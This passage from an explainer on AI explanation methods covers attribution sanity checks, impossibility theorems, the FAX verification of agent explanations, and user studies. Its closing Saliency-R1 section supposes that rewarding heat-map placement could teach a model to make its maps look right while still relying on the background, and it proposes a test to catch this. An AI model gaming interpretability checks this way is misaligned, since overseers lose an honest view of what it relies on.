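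Later work made these checks less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the task can confound them. If the object is the only thing in the picture, maps of a trained and a scrambled model may both outline it, because there is nothing else to highlight. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) showed that strongly active channels in the lower layers tend to keep a large influence on the output after the layers above them are randomized. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, so a method whose maps change more is not necessarily better.

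Passing these checks is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a program that used the model's weights to seed a random picture would pass every time. The checks are best for finding faults, as Huber and colleagues did in one kind of saliency map for Atari agents.

### When the scores cannot answer the question

Some questions are beyond certain attribution methods even when the scores are exact. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their argument rests on four premises:

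1. The method has completeness.
2. The method is linear, so if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
3. The possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this.
4. The question is about behaviour near the input, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, while the reference lies further away.

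SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the first two premises. If all the theorem's premises hold, then in the worst case no rule for answering the question from the scores does better than guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. Take the reference 0, the input 1 and these two functions:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12,\\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

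Both $f$ and $g$ are 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.8. Someone who sees only the score can't tell the two models apart, so they must answer "raising $x$ raises the output" with the same probability $p$ for both. They are then right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1-p$. Their average accuracy over the two models is 1/2 for any $p$, the same as if they ignored the score and tossed a coin.

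The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave like $g$. It also doesn't cover every question, since the score correctly measures how much the output changes between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients and Grad-CAM because they lack completeness, but that doesn't make them reliable. A gradient shows the effect of a very small change but doesn't reliably show the effect of a larger one.

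For an agent with numerical inputs, the action probability is a function like $f$ or $g$, so the argument applies here too. A SHAP value for the drone's distance to an obstacle does not necessarily show what the drone would do if it were slightly closer. For text, the premises fit the embeddings better than the words, because a word such as "not" cannot be increased slightly.

Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that querying the model directly can answer a question once it is specific. For $f$ and $g$, one evaluation each at 1.1 is enough. The same method works for the Seaquest agent and its oxygen gauge. It takes longer when each evaluation is a whole run of an agent. It also requires knowing what to ask, and people often turn to attributions because they don't. In that case, as with the Atari heat maps, scores can help them choose what to test directly.

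### Checking explanations written by an AI agent

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) builds this procedure into a system in which one AI explains another. A language model calls explanation tools such as SHAP and uses their results to draft an explanation in ordinary sentences. The method, FAX, then splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the explained model, with up to three tool calls per claim.

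Suppose a draft explanation includes the claim that an agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game state and run the agent again. If the action stays the same, FAX removes or rewrites the claim. It either leaves out claims it can't settle or marks them as uncertain.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on three agents in Crafter, an open-world game. Two were rewarded, one for seeking diamonds and the other for hoarding items, and the third was penalized for attacking monsters. Each of the 41 test cases contains an agent, a state and a question, such as when the agent will sleep. To score an explanation, a language model derives five predictions from it. Each prediction pairs a change to the state with the action the agent should then take. The agent then plays from each changed state, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

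| Explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results shown directly | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Tools, no verification | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Tools and general reflection | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Tools and verification (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Fluency barely predicted faithfulness. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft hardly improved faithfulness, so rewriting alone does not explain FAX's improvement. On identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher than general reflection and did better in 34 of the 41 cases. But Kim and colleagues didn't include a comparison in which the other systems got the same number of extra tests, not aimed at particular claims. FAX also has an advantage because its explanations are scored the same way it tests claims, by changing a state and running the agent. And each explanation is scored on its own five tests, so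 one that makes simple claims may get easier tests.

FAX can also reject a true claim when causes overlap, just as hiding only one of two ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man can fail to reveal that ghost's importance. Verification raised average token use per question from about 14,900 to 38,700.

The paper's other experiments show that general knowledge can raise a faithfulness score. On standard data about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model with no access to explanation tools scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX and 0.5 for guessing. It could often predict the classifiers' outputs from what it knew about these topics. Kim and colleagues then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it. FAX scored 0.71, while the language model without tools fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text.

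### What people learn from explanations

Kim and colleagues used a language model to simulate the user in their benchmark and ran no study with people. Other researchers have tested whether explanations help people understand agents.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, divided 124 people without AI training into four groups. All watched an agent play a simple strategy game and predicted its next actions. One group saw heat maps, one saw bars from reward decomposition, one saw both, and one saw neither. The researchers also scored how well participants understood how the agent made decisions.

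Only the group that saw both explanations understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. This alone doesn't show that two explanations were better than one, which would need a direct comparison. Using both also took disproportionately more mental effort, and in some situations this group predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group.

This is a reason to be cautious about hybrid explanations. Heat maps show where the agent's attention seems to be, and reward bars show what it expects to gain. Grad-CAM and SHAP both show which inputs mattered, so showing both may add less information for a similar effort. For the drone controller, a full explanation of one moment has three heat maps and 18 scores for the state features, and the drone acts ten times a second. The short texts that He and colleagues generate reduce this load, but nobody has tested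 them in this way.

Two other studies combined explanations of single decisions with summaries of an agent's behaviour. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed people videos of Pac-Man agents, with or without heat maps. People understood the agents significantly better when the videos showed important moments rather than random ones. Adding heat maps mostly made no significant improvement, though there was some evidence that they helped people see what information an agent used. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), Septon, Huber and colleagues found that reward decomposition was generally more useful than summaries for recognizing an agent's priorities, but that summaries gave additional help when the agents' preferences differed only slightly.

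These studies measure how useful an explanation is, not how faithful it is. A faithful heat map can fail such a test because people misread it, and people can use common sense to predict an agent's actions correctly while believing a false explanation.

### Training a model to have good heat maps

Saliency-R1 uses heat maps to train a model rather than to inspect it. Gong and colleagues' maps show which parts of an image contribute to an answer by way of the model's written reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward for a correct answer, a reward for the right format, and a third for the share of the map $M$ that falls inside a box around the relevant part of the image:

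$$R_{\text{map}} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{box}} M_i}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{image}} M_i}.$$

They used 8,080 images with questions, answers and boxes. On test images, the share inside the box rose as follows for the model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Share of the map inside the box |
|---|---|
| Original model | 19.26% |
| Worked examples | 23.65% |
| Reinforcement learning without the map reward | 25.32% |
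| Worked examples and reinforcement learning with the map reward | 30.08% |

The rise in the share doesn't show that the maps are faithful, although Gong and colleagues present it as better interpretability and treat a well-placed map as a sign of faithful reasoning. The box marks where a person thinks the model should look, so a faithful map can fall outside it. This can happen when a classifier recognizes boats by the water, for example. The training also rewarded a higher share, so the rise shows that the training worked on new images.

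The model's answers also improved, scoring 1.5% higher across nine benchmarks than those of a model trained without the map reward. Training with the map reward alone came within 0.6% of the full method, even though that reward doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. This suggests that the training changed how the model uses images, not just how its maps look.

The maps may still have become less faithful. They count only the direct contributions that pass from image tokens through the attention layers, and they drop negative ones. Gong and colleagues accept this simplification because it makes the maps fast enough for training. Before training, nothing pushes the model to exploit what the maps leave out. Training then rewards any change that moves the map into the box, whether or not the model's actual reliance on the image shifts too. For example, tokens inside the box could pick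 up information from the background in earlier layers and pass it on. The map would then be bright inside the box while the answer still depended on the background. The penalty for overlapping maps in Liu and colleagues' VAE weakened those maps as evidence in a similar way.

Gong and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests, and their maps did well. When they deleted the top 5% of pixels, the rescaled log-probability of image captions was 70.96, compared with 76.42 for the next best method. But they ran these tests on the original 3-billion-parameter model, before the map reward could affect it.

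The map can still be evidence about the trained model if someone tests it again after training. One could hide everything outside the box, then separately everything inside it, and measure how much each changes the answer's log-probability before and after training. If the model has learned to rely on the relevant region, hiding the background should change the log-probability less after training than before. If this effect hasn't shrunk but the map has moved into the box, training has changed the map without changing what the model relies on.
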